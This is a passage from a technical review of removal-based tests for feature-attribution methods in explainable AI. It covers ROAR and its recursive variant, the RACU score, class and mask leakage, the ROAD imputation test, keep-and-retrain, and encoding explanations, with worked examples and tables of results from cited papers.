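Redundancy can also distort deletion tests that don't involve retraining, if the model already uses several redundant features at once. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes this for remote-sensing images, where similar class-relevant patterns repeat across a scene. Deleting pixels in order of score, highest first, lowers the model's output only slowly because the same pattern is still visible elsewhere.

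### Sixteen features and one hidden signal

The artificial dataset that Hooker's group used to try out ROAR follows the formula

$$\mathbf x = \frac{\mathbf a z}{10} + \mathbf d\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = \begin{cases} 1 & z > 0 \\ 0 & z \le 0.\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf x$ holds the 16 features, $z$ is the hidden signal that sets the label, $\eta$ is noise that all the features share, and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. The values of $z$, $\eta$ and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution, afresh for every example. The vectors $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf d$ set how strongly each feature depends on the signal and the shared noise. Hooker's group drew these vectors once and kept them fixed, with $\mathbf a$ nonzero only for features 1 to 4.

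The shared noise is about ten times as strong as the signal, so an informative feature is almost useless alone. With $a_i = d_i = 1$, it predicts the label correctly 53% of the time. A linear model does much better by combining features so that the shared noise cancels. Features 5 to 16 contain no information about $z$, but they measure $\eta$, so the model can use them to cancel the noise.

Hooker's group compared three feature rankings: the true one (informative features first), a random one, and the true one inverted. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even with the inverted ranking, so that ranking appeared to work. The long plateau in accuracy appeared only with retraining.

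For example, let $a_i = 1$ for the four informative features, let $d_i = 1$ for every feature except feature 4, where it is −1, and give each feature its own independent extra noise. The best linear model puts weights of about 0.875 on features 1 to 3, 1.125 on feature 4 and −0.125 on each of the other twelve, so the shared noise cancels almost exactly. Removing all twelve uninformative features without retraining leaves $1.5\eta$ of noise in the model's output, compared with a signal of only $0.375z$. Retraining adjusts the four remaining weights so that the noise cancels again, and the model loses almost no accuracy.

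| Ranking | 4 removed, no retraining | 4 removed, retrained | 12 removed, no retraining | 12 removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random | 63 | 82 | 54 | 68 |
| Inverted | 69 | 85 | 58 | 83 |

*Calculated accuracy in per cent for these values of* $\mathbf a$ *and* $\mathbf d$*, assuming unlimited data. The full model scores 85. If the signal in a linear model's output is* $s$ *times as large as the noise, accuracy is* $\tfrac12 + \arctan(s)/\pi$*.*

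Statisticians call features like 5 to 16 suppressor variables. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can diagnose better if it uses age to correct the reading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reduces this to two features, $x_1 = a_1\varsigma + d_1\rho$ and $x_2 = d_2\rho$, where $\varsigma$ is the signal and $\rho$ the distractor. The weights $1/a_1$ and $-d_1/(a_1d_2)$ recover the signal perfectly, so the second feature gets a nonzero weight although it is unrelated to the label.

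Haufe and colleagues object that removing a suppressor lowers performance, so removal tests, including ROAR, make an attribution that names it look faithful. Whether this is a fault depends on what the attribution is for. A high score for age would mislead someone looking for causes of the disease. But the model uses age, so an attribution meant to describe the model should include it. Similarly, the "true" ranking of Hooker's features describes the data rather than the model. The inverted ranking describes the fixed linear model poorly, but that model does rely on the twelve features it ranks highest, as the fall from 85% to 58% shows.

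### Does a late drop reveal redundancy?

Hooker's group hoped that other features would stand in for the ones removed, and the artificial data support this. When the four informative features in the worked example are removed one at a time, with retraining after each removal, accuracy falls from 85% to 83%, 80%, 74%, and finally 50%. The first removal lowers accuracy by less than two points and the last by 24, even though the ranking is perfect.

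Results on photographs are harder to interpret. The benchmark stopped at 90% removal on ImageNet, where accuracy after IG-guided removal was still 68.20%, so the curve can't show whether a sharp drop comes later or not at all. If there is one, it probably lies beyond 90%, since even a random 1% of the pixels is enough for 45% accuracy.

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with seven attribution methods. For IG, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. They concluded that these three methods do not identify the features that contribute to the prediction. Accuracy fell earlier with the other four, which included Grad-CAM (a form of class activation mapping) and the group's own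 method, InputIBA.

The contrast is some evidence that redundancy alone isn't the explanation, since all the methods were tested on the same pictures. But Grad-CAM and one other method did slightly better than InputIBA, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this was because their score maps are smooth. When they blurred InputIBA's maps, its results became similar to those of the other two. Blurring adds no information about the network, but it makes ROAR remove pixels next to the high-scoring ones, and in a photograph these neighbours are the likeliest substitutes. So part of the gap between the two groups may come from how thoroughly a ranking removes the substitutes. A drop at 70% could mean either that the scores are wrong or that they are right but scattered, and we can't tell which from the shape of the curve.

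### Recomputing the scores after each removal

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* attacks redundancy directly, with a procedure called Recursive ROAR:

1. Train a model on the full data and compute attribution scores for every example.
2. In each example, mask the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) with the highest scores.
3. Train a new model on the masked data and measure its performance.
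4. Compute the scores again, using the new model and the masked examples.
5. Mask the next 10% by the new scores, and keep everything that was already masked.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no tokens are left, and compare the curve with one for random masking.

Plain ROAR takes all its rankings from the first model, so a substitute such as "liked" in the film review keeps its low score. In the recursive version, the second model has to use the substitute, so a faithful attribution method gives it a high score and the next round masks it.

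The paper validates the procedure on Hooker's artificial data, using the weights of a linear model as the attribution. The recursive curve was identical to that of the true ranking. Plain ROAR did worse because of how linear models distribute weight across features. If feature 4 in the worked example carries a weaker signal, with $a_4 = 0.3$, and $d_i = 1$ for every feature, the first model's weights are about 0.79 for each of features 1 to 3, 0.09 for feature 4, and −0.21 for each of the twelve uninformative features, so feature 4 ranks last by absolute weight.

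Plain ROAR therefore removes features 1 to 3 and then the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy stays at 57% or higher until only feature 4 is left. The recursive procedure retrains the model after removing features 1 to 3, so the model has to rely on feature 4. The weight of feature 4 rises to 0.28, while the others shrink to −0.02. The procedure then removes feature 4, and accuracy falls to 50% after four removals, as it does with the true ranking.

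### One number for the whole curve

The same paper summarises each curve in a single score, the relative area between curves (RACU). Let $r_i$ be the share of tokens masked at level $i$, from $r_1 = 0$ to $r_I = 1$. Let $p_i$ be the performance when the attribution chooses the tokens, and $b_i$ the performance when chance does. Then

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac12 (r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i - p_i) + (b_{i+1}-p_{i+1})\big]}{\sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \tfrac12 (r_{i+1}-r_i)\big[(b_i - b_I) + (b_{i+1}-b_I)\big]} .$$

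The numerator is the area by which the attribution's curve lies below the random one. The denominator is the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. A score of zero means the attribution is no better than random on balance, and a curve above the random one gives a negative score.

Suppose an experimenter masks 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the tokens. Random masking gives accuracies of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, and masking by attribution gives 90, 70, 60, 55 and 50%. The gaps between the two curves are 0, 10, 10, 5 and 0 points, so the area between them is 6.25. The random curve is 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 points above the 50% floor, which gives an area of 20. RACU is 6.25/20, or about 31%.

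The score is only roughly independent of the step size, though the paper recommends it partly for that independence. Both curves start from the same unmasked performance, so even an attribution that brought accuracy down to 50% at the first step would score 75% in this example, not 100%. With 10% steps and the same straight random curve, the best possible score would be 90%.

### The diabetes records

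Recursive ROAR gave different results from plain ROAR on a set of hospital records used to detect whether a patient has diabetes. The records average 2,207 tokens and, according to the paper, contain many redundancies. The gradient method did not count as faithful under plain ROAR but did under Recursive ROAR, with RACU scores of 57% for a recurrent network and 58% for RoBERTa. Gradient × Input changed from inconclusive to faithful for both models, and IG did so for RoBERTa.

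This is good evidence that plain ROAR can miss a useful attribution method because of redundancy, but weaker evidence about the scores for the original model. Both procedures mask the same first 10%, since the scores haven't been recomputed yet, so the two curves agree at that level apart from training noise. The difference comes entirely from later rounds, when the recomputed scores describe retrained models. The gradient scores may have been right about the original model, or they may have become accurate only after the first slices were removed. The paper acknowledges that its test concerns an architecture and not one trained model.

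A successor avoids this problem by keeping the recursion and dropping the retraining. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune a language model on ordinary examples and on examples with a random share of the tokens masked, from none to all. The model learns to handle masked text, so the tester can mask some tokens, recompute the scores and mask more without changing the weights. Madsen and colleagues kept the recomputing step because redundancy would otherwise still interfere. The method requires this special fine-tuning, so it can't be used to test a model that was deployed without it.

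### Where recursion falls short

A slice of 10% can be too coarse. The scores within a slice all come from the same model, so a substitute feature that this model did not use stays in the input until the next round. RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens of each diabetes record, so the first slice is about 51 tokens. Masking that slice by IG score reduced performance to 65%, whereas masking only ten tokens, one at a time with scores recomputed after each, reduced it to 55%. On the third bAbI task, gradient scores gave 65% after a first slice of about 30 tokens, but 30% after ten single tokens. The single-token tests stopped at ten because every step needs a new round of training. The paper's broad conclusions held up, but the gaps are large enough that an unfavourable result with 10% slices could still be due to redundancy.

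On some datasets, masking changes performance too little for any ranking to show an effect. If the classes are very unequal in size, or the length of a text gives away its label, performance stays high even when every token is masked. The paper reports a test for this, with a clear case in SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Only the first sentence could be masked. With all of it masked, the recurrent network still scored 67%, compared with 78% on the full input and 34% for always guessing the most common class, because the second sentence often gives away the answer on its own. Masking the whole first sentence therefore lowers the score by only 11 points. When this difference is very small, RACU divides by a number near zero and becomes unstable.

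### Planting and measuring redundancy

Nobody knows how much redundancy real data contains, so Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues built artificial time series for *TempShap* (2026). Two features were equally noisy copies of one signal, and six others were pure noise. They varied the correlation between the copies and measured how much a model's error grew when both were masked. They then checked what share of this joint effect each attribution method credited to the pair.

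| Correlation between the copies | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104 ± 8 | 50 ± 3 |
| 0.80 | 109 ± 10 | 42 ± 8 |
| 0.20 | 72 ± 47 | 84 ± 32 |

*Per cent of the pair's joint effect that each method credits to the two features, mean and standard deviation over ten runs, from Zhao and colleagues.*

Leave-one-out masks each feature alone and records the damage. The 50% in the first row is about what a model that averages the two copies would produce. Masking one copy halves the prediction, which under squared error does a quarter of the damage of masking both, so the two copies' scores add up to one half. Shapley values also include the case in which the other copy is already masked, where masking the remaining copy does the other three quarters of the damage. Each copy gets the average of one quarter and three quarters, so together they account for all of the damage.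 At a correlation of 0.20, the two methods give indistinguishable results, as they should if redundancy causes the difference.

Zhao and colleagues did not retrain. If they had, leave-one-out would have given the pair almost no credit at a correlation of 0.98, as in the example with two exact copies. Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs but makes the effect of redundancy worse.

They also tested rankings on three real datasets, again without retraining. When they replaced each deleted value with that input's average, deleting inputs in order of their Shapley values lowered performance faster than the leave-one-out order did in 26 of 27 runs. The advantage did not persist when they replaced deleted values with ones inferred from the remaining inputs. Redundancy would explain this, because a deleted input can be reconstructed from the inputs correlated with it. If so, the deletion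 method also determines how much redundancy affects the test.

Cai and colleagues reduce the effect of redundancy by freezing the hidden layers of the explained model and retraining only the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a class. They do this because their remedy for the sign problem, ranking features by the size of their scores, does not help with redundancy, since an unused substitute still gets a low score. If the hidden layers ignore a substitute completely, the new final layer cannot recover it. This works for the example with two copies, but it will not rule out every substitute in a large network, whose hidden layers may extract plenty of information that the original final layer barely used.

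*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes another measure, a score called ERI-R that compares a method's attributions before and after redundant features are merged into one. A score of 1 means that the attributions did not change. The paper argues that a reliable method should not arbitrarily favour one of two identical features, and notes that SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods, can give them unequal credit. But some models do favour one of two identical features, either by chance during training or because the modeller wanted the model to use few inputs. Unequal credit is faithful to such a model, and an even split would describe the data rather than the model.

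## Can the removal itself give the answer away?

Retraining lets a network adapt to inputs with missing features, but the network can also learn from the pattern of removal. If the choice of what to remove depends on the label, this pattern can contain cues that were not in the original data. Accuracy can then stay high even if the attribution was right and the removed features had no substitutes.

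### Words that survive in only one class

Suppose an attribution method correctly scores "bad" as strong evidence of a negative film review. ROAR then masks "bad" in the negative reviews. In a positive review ("not bad at all"), the word barely supports the positive label, so it gets a low score and stays. After masking, a review that still contains "bad" is very likely positive, and the retrained model can learn this rule. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* calls this class leakage.

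The paper gives a second example with the word "and", which has a slight chance association with positive reviews. Suppose "and" occurs in 60% of positive reviews and 40% of negative ones, with equal numbers of each. A model that knows only whether the word is present is right 60% of the time. If "and" is then masked in every positive review and in no negative one, it appears only in negative reviews. The retrained model gets every positive review right and 40% of the negative ones, for an overall accuracy of 70%. Masking the word where it supported the correct label has raised accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the model ignores the mask symbols.

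This leak arises because the experimenter computes the scores for the true label, on both the training and test data. The paper uses the true label because, if the scores explained the model's mistakes, masking the words behind a mistake would help the next model, and the test would mix up faithfulness with the model's error rate. But a mask that depends on the true label can add label information that wasn't in the input. A mask computed only from the input and the model can't do that, although it can make existing information easier to use. Someone using an attribution method in practice doesn't know the true label, so the extra information exists only in the benchmark.

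A performance curve that rises as more words are masked is a clear sign of leakage. On the third bAbI task, RoBERTa's performance rises slightly at 60% masking. IG's summary score there is −27.9% (95% interval from −77% to about −10%), which is worse than random masking. Leakage may be part of the reason, but performance on this task varies so much between training runs that the score is weak evidence of leakage. In the paper, the problem appears mostly on the artificial bAbI tasks, and with plain ROAR also on SNLI with the recurrent network.

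Recomputing the scores helps somewhat. Once "and" marks negative reviews, the next model should rely on it, and a faithful method will then rank it highly in those reviews, so it gets masked. But each newly masked slice can cause a new leak. A small leak is hard to notice because it only slows the fall in accuracy, and a summary score hides even a visible rise in accuracy.

According to the paper, class leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more. This is true of ROAR, where a good method should lower accuracy. In keep-and-retrain, a good method should preserve accuracy, so label information in the pattern of removal would make a method look more faithful.

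### The shape of the hole

The positions of the removed pixels can also reveal the label, even if every remaining feature is useless. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that the retrained model can use these positions as additional cues. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues worked out how much this matters.

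Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image after the experimenter has filled the holes. The information that $x'$ and $M$ together carry about the class splits in two ways:

$$I(C; x', M) = I(C;M) + I(C;x'\mid M) = I(C;x') + I(C;M\mid x').$$

Rearranging gives the decomposition that Rong and colleagues use:

$$I(C;x') = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

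The left side is the information available to the retrained model, which sets upper and lower bounds on the accuracy an ideal classifier could reach. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the altered image adds about the class when the mask is already known. The second, the mask information, is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The last term, called the mitigator, is what the mask would add when the altered image is already known. If the altered image shows exactly where the holes are, the mitigator is zero and all the mask information leaks.

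Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a white image, with equal odds. The attribution marks the object exactly, and the experimenter removes all of it. Only white background remains, so the feature information is zero, while the mask carries one bit. If the experimenter fills the hole with grey, the retrained model sees a grey patch on the left or right and scores 100%. If the fill is white, all the altered images are identical, the mitigator is one bit, and accuracy falls to 50%. The same perfect attribution therefore looks useless with the grey fill and excellent with the white one.

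Rong and colleagues looked for this leak on CIFAR-10, using IG, guided backpropagation and three noise-based variants of each. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the black-and-white masks alone. For SmoothGrad applied to IG, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the complete images. They then trained a small network to find the pixels overwritten with the mean colour. It made almost no errors, so the mitigator must be close to zero.

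The experiment shows that high accuracy after retraining, at least with these masks, is poor evidence that the surviving pixels are informative. They conclude that the pixel values play no important role in the evaluation, which goes a bit far. The masks would let a retrained network do well without using the surviving pixels, but those pixels might allow the same accuracy without the masks, since both can carry the same information.

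### Filling the holes from their neighbours

The obvious remedy is to make the holes hard to see. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on one another and must be solved together. The experimenter then adds a little random noise, because otherwise a network could learn to spot pixels that are exact averages of their surroundings. This method, called noisy linear imputation, works because nearby pixels are similar. On CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between direct neighbours and 0.82 between diagonal ones. The hole-finding network made many more errors on images filled this way.

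The new filling also changed how the attribution methods ranked. With mean-colour filling, SmoothGrad on IG came last of four IG-based methods when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, and came first when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first. Leakage would produce this reversal, because an informative mask raises accuracy in both tests, and high accuracy counts against a method in the first test and for it in the second. With noisy linear imputation, SmoothGrad on IG came first in both tests, followed by plain IG, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad.

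| Rankings of attribution methods compared | Mean-colour filling | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-first and lowest-first removal, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-first removal | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, lowest-first removal | 0.09 | 0.94 |

*Rank correlation across eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, from Rong and colleagues. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.*

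Retraining made little difference to the ranking of attribution methods once the removed pixels were filled in ways that were hard to detect, so Rong and colleagues propose skipping it. Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills in the removed pixels by noisy linear imputation and then queries the original model. Evaluating IG took 33 seconds with ROAD and 65 minutes with ROAR on the same hardware.

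The agreement between the two removal orders is good evidence that leakage caused much of the earlier conflict, but weaker evidence that the new order is correct, because interpolation has a bias of its own. It almost fully restores a single missing pixel surrounded by intact neighbours, but not the middle of a large missing patch. Rankings that remove whole patches therefore destroy more information than rankings that scatter their deletions, whether or not their scores are more faithful. Cai and colleagues also object that methods like IG measure importance relative to a baseline, so a test that fills the holes with something else may not be testing what the scores describe. Rong and colleagues doubt that perfect agreement between the removal orders is desirable, since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones.

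### Evidence for the wrong class

Highest-first removal leaves informative features in place when their scores are negative, and disguising the holes does not change that. Cai and colleagues argue that removing the other features can make these remaining ones better evidence than they were before.

Their argument concerns features that two classes share. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be separate groups of features. For class $y$, they call $S_1$ primary evidence and $S_2$ secondary evidence if

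$$I(S_1;y) > I(S_2;y) \gg 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad I(S_2;y^*) > I(S_2;y)$$

for some other class $y^*$. Secondary evidence says something about $y$ but more about $y^*$, so it can get a negative score in images of $y$ and a positive one in images of $y^*$. Highest-first removal then deletes it from the images of $y^*$ and leaves it in the images of $y$. Their Theorem 1 states that the information $S_2$ carries about $y$ goes up as a result.

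Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and a feature occurs in 60% of class A, 90% of class B and none of the others. Before any removal, an image with the feature is more likely to be a B than an A, by 60% to 40%. If the experimenter removes the feature from class B but not from class A, any image that still has it must be an A. Assuming that an image with the feature removed looks like one that never had it, the information the feature gives about whether an image belongs to A rises from 0.09 to 0.23 bits.

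| Information carried by the feature | Original data | Removed from B only | Removed at random from 90% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the image is an A | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Which of the ten classes it is | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

*Calculated values in bits.*

The theorem is about the first row. Accuracy on a ten-class task depends more on the second row, where the information falls by half, so the theorem alone doesn't imply that accuracy will hold up. But random removal leaves only 0.04 bits, about a sixth of what signed removal leaves, which could explain why a sensible ranking looks worse than random.

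The theorem also needs more conditions than its statement suggests. The proof assumes equally common classes, a feature that only two of them share, and removal of that feature from all of one class and none of the other. (The paper sketches an extension to features that several classes share.) It also assumes that the feature is more common than class A. Cai and colleagues treat this as a consequence of the sharing, but it doesn't follow. With ten classes, a feature in 40% of A and 50% of B occurs in 9% of all images, while A makes up 10%. Finally, the proof replaces an exact difference with a first-order approximation, which can give the wrong answer. For example, with three equally common classes, a feature that occurs in 5% of A, all of B and none of C meets all the stated conditions. Yet removing it from B reduces the information it carries about A from 0.17 to 0.03 bits, because the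 feature almost ruled out A before removal, whereas afterwards it identifies A with certainty but occurs in only 5% of A's images.

So the increase isn't guaranteed, though it will be common for features that are frequent in both classes. It happens the same way as with "and", which disappeared from positive reviews, so its presence proved that a review was negative. Negative scores can cause class leakage, but a word can also remain in only one class because its score there is positive but smaller.

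Ranking by absolute value is a direct remedy, since a feature with a large negative score in A is then removed from A as well. In an example from Cai and colleagues, removal by absolute IG score brought accuracy after retraining 6% below the random baseline, while removal by signed score left it higher. This fits the improvement that Hooker's group got from squaring the scores. The question of sign hardly comes up in regression. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to numerical predictions and measures the size of the error regardless of direction, on the grounds that such a test should respond to the magnitude of the attributions and ignore their signs.

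### How softmax turns support into a negative score

Cai and colleagues show that an attribution method can give negative scores to parts of the object it is explaining without having made a mistake. The last step of most classifiers, softmax, turns the raw output for each class into a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. A feature can raise the raw output for the correct class and still lower that class's probability, if it raises another class's output more.

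Let $q_k$ be the probability of class $k$ without the feature, and let $\xi_k$ be the amount that the feature adds to the raw output for class $k$. With the feature, the probability of class $y$ becomes

$$\frac{q_y e^{\xi_y}}{\sum_k q_k e^{\xi_k}},$$

which is lower than $q_y$ exactly when

$$e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k\neq y} \frac{q_k}{1-q_y}\, e^{\xi_k}.$$

The right side is the average of $e^{\xi_k}$ over the other classes, weighted by how likely each one was. If this inequality holds and $\xi_y$ is positive, the paper calls the feature a weak positive contributor. According to its Theorem 2, the correct attribution of such a feature to the final probability is negative.

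Suppose three classes are equally likely, and a feature then adds 1 to the raw output for class 1, 2 to the raw output for class 2, and nothing to the raw output for class 3. The probability of class 1 falls from 33% to 24% even though its raw output rises, because $e^1 \approx 2.7$ is less than the average of $e^2$ and $e^0$, which is about 4.2.

In the paper's MNIST examples, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1, and those of a 9 form a 4. These scores make sense because, for example, a vertical stroke belongs to a 7 but is even better evidence for a 1. After highest-first removal, what remains of a 7 looks like a 1, and the retrained network can learn that this shape now means 7. The theorem shows that a correct attribution can behave this way, but not how many of the negative scores in a real map are correct.

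### The same rankings under both tests

Cai and colleagues ran ROAR and KEAR (keep-and-retrain) with a small convolutional network on MNIST, a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNet-B0 on STL-10. They removed 90% of the features each time and retrained with the original settings.

| Dataset (clean accuracy) | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (99.04) | ROAR | 78.62 ± 0.29 | 88.93 ± 0.26 | 89.30 ± 0.64 | 97.02 ± 0.13 |
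| | KEAR | 78.62 ± 0.29 | 94.38 ± 0.14 | 97.34 ± 0.17 | 98.99 ± 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 (94.43) | ROAR | 63.34 ± 1.79 | 74.05 ± 0.72 | 84.16 ± 0.72 | 79.54 ± 1.58 |
| | KEAR | 63.34 ± 1.79 | 72.58 ± 0.69 | 83.45 ± 0.59 | 83.86 ± 1.10 |
| STL-10 (80.91) | ROAR | 60.19 ± 0.83 | 62.16 ± 0.93 | 65.85 ± 0.25 | 60.66 ± 0.24 |
| | KEAR | 60.19 ± 0.83 | 60.42 ± 0.63 | 62.71 ± 0.26 | 71.99 ± 0.21 |

*Accuracy in per cent after retraining, mean and standard deviation over five runs, from Cai and colleagues. Lower is better under ROAR, and higher is better under KEAR.*

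On MNIST, IG appears to fail under ROAR, but under KEAR, keeping only the tenth of the pixels that IG ranks highest gives 98.99% accuracy, almost the same as on complete images. Cai and colleagues conclude that IG does find the influential features and that its poor ROAR result is due to the sign problem.

They also dispute Hooker and colleagues' verdict on keep-and-retrain, saying that their own results show it discriminates well between methods. This holds on two datasets. The gap between the best and worst of the three methods is 11.6 points under KEAR and 5.2 under ROAR on STL-10, and 11.3 and 10.1 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ROAR separates them more, by 8.1 points to 4.6. Some of the KEAR differences are also within noise, such as IG's lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 and the gradient's lead over random on STL-10. With only three methods, this is modest support, and a test that separates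 methods clearly can still measure the wrong thing.

### Selected features as a code

Keep-and-retrain can also leak the label, because the choice of which features to keep can reveal it to the retrained model. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found an extreme case in L2X, a method that trains two networks together. A selector network sees the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor network predicts the label from those features alone. When the selector could choose only one pixel of each MNIST image, the predictor still recognised 96.0% of the digits.

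A single pixel carries very little information about a digit. The selector had recognised the digit itself and used the pixel's position as a code for it. Jethani and colleagues prove that this is optimal for a family of such methods that penalise every extra feature. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution never selects more than one feature. They warn that a model retrained on the selected features could learn the code too.

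The alternative, EVAL-X, trains an evaluator on images with each feature removed at random with probability one half. Which features are missing has nothing to do with the image, so the evaluator never learns to predict the label from the pattern of removal. The experimenter then measures the evaluator's accuracy on the features that the attribution method selected.

| Selection method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X |
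|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

*Accuracy in per cent on MNIST, from Jethani and colleagues. Guessing gives about 10%.*

REAL-X, a selection method from the same paper, trains its predictor on random selections to keep the selections from encoding the answer. BASE-X omits this protection. When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough for a diagnosis, with 1 the best. REAL-X averaged 1.08 and L2X 3.57.

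*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition of encoding. Let $x_v$ be the values of a group of features $v$, and let $E_v$ be 1 if the method selects exactly that group and 0 otherwise. The method is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, knowing both $x_v$ and $E_v$ gives more information about the label than knowing $x_v$ alone.

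Their main example uses three fair coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9. If $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explanation selects $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, and never selects $c$. A model retrained on the selected feature and its position scores 90%, the same as with all three features, because the position reveals $c$. A model retrained on the other two features scores 50%, since the informative one is always missing. So the explanation gets the best possible score under both keep-and-retrain and ROAR, even though it omits $c$, which the label depends on in every case. Across both values of $c$, $a$ alone predicts the label only 70% of the time.

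This weakens the usual reading of a drop in accuracy under ROAR too, because even the largest possible drop can go with an incomplete explanation. EVAL-X does better but isn't a full solution. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot be encoding. But if the explanation may select only one feature, the encoding one reaches 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for an honest explanation that always selects $c$. The evaluator guesses that the label equals the selected value, and the encoding explanation selects $a$ or $b$ only in the cases where that guess is right 90% of the time. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found this weakness in practice on film reviews, where ten-token explanations that encoded the model's predicted label reached 83.7% accuracy under EVAL-X without using anything else from the model. Puli and colleagues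 therefore propose another score, STRIPE-X, which also accounts for how much the selection reveals beyond the selected values. With it they found encoding in explanations that large language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews.

### How much do the keep results show?

IG has no selector that learns to encode the answer in its choice of features, so the L2X result doesn't directly apply. But the CIFAR-10 masks show that the shape of a mask built from an IG-based ranking can still reveal the class, which improves the ranking's keep-and-retrain score.

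The table gives another reason for caution, because beating the random baseline under KEAR evidently doesn't show that a method puts the right features at the top. With 90% removed, KEAR keeps the top tenth of a ranking and ROAR keeps the bottom tenth. Cai and colleagues suggest in their appendix that the top tenth should give the higher accuracy if the method works, and that the opposite result suggests the scores have the wrong sign. IG passes this check on all three datasets, but the gradient and SmoothGrad pass only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on SmoothGrad's bottom tenth reached 84.16% accuracy, compared with 83.45% for its top tenth and 63.34% for a random tenth. SmoothGrad therefore beats random by 20 points under KEAR even though the two ends of its ranking are about equally useful.

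On MNIST, IG may also have an advantage that depends little on the network. It multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero, and the highest and lowest scores can only fall on the strokes of the digit. The top and bottom tenths will then both contain far more of the strokes than a random tenth, which would explain why IG scores 98.99% under one test and 97.02% under the other. Ranking pixels by brightness alone would give much of the same advantage, but the small-scale tests include only random removal as a control.

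The STL-10 result is the strongest evidence for IG in the table. IG's top tenth gives 71.99%, while its bottom tenth gives 60.66%, about the same as a random tenth. A good ranking would produce a gap in this direction, although a more revealing mask at the top could still account for some of it.

Cai and colleagues also judge their scheme partly by whether it puts IG first. Before reporting the results, they say that theory leads them to expect IG to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they count the match as a point in favour of keep-and-retrain. The same results can't then serve as independent evidence that IG is faithful, which ROAR's results had put in doubt, though the reasoning is fair for someone who already trusts the theory. They don't treat IG's success as a requirement, however. When IG did barely better than random on a transformer in a variant that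 retrains only the final layer, they reported this as a failure of IG and looked for its causes.

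## Is random removal a fair comparison?

The gradient, SmoothGrad and IG performed worse than random removal in the original benchmark, and again when Cai and colleagues repeated the test. In both tests, random removal took out single pixels scattered over the whole image. This is only one way to remove pixels without using the model, and it does unusually little damage.

Song and colleagues compared two kinds of random removal in a paper first posted in 2023 and revised for a workshop at ICML 2026. They removed either scattered random pixels or one rectangular block at a random position from the images in CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. Then they retrained a ResNet-50 on what was left.

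| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One block | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

*Test accuracy in per cent after retraining on CUB-200, from Song and colleagues.*

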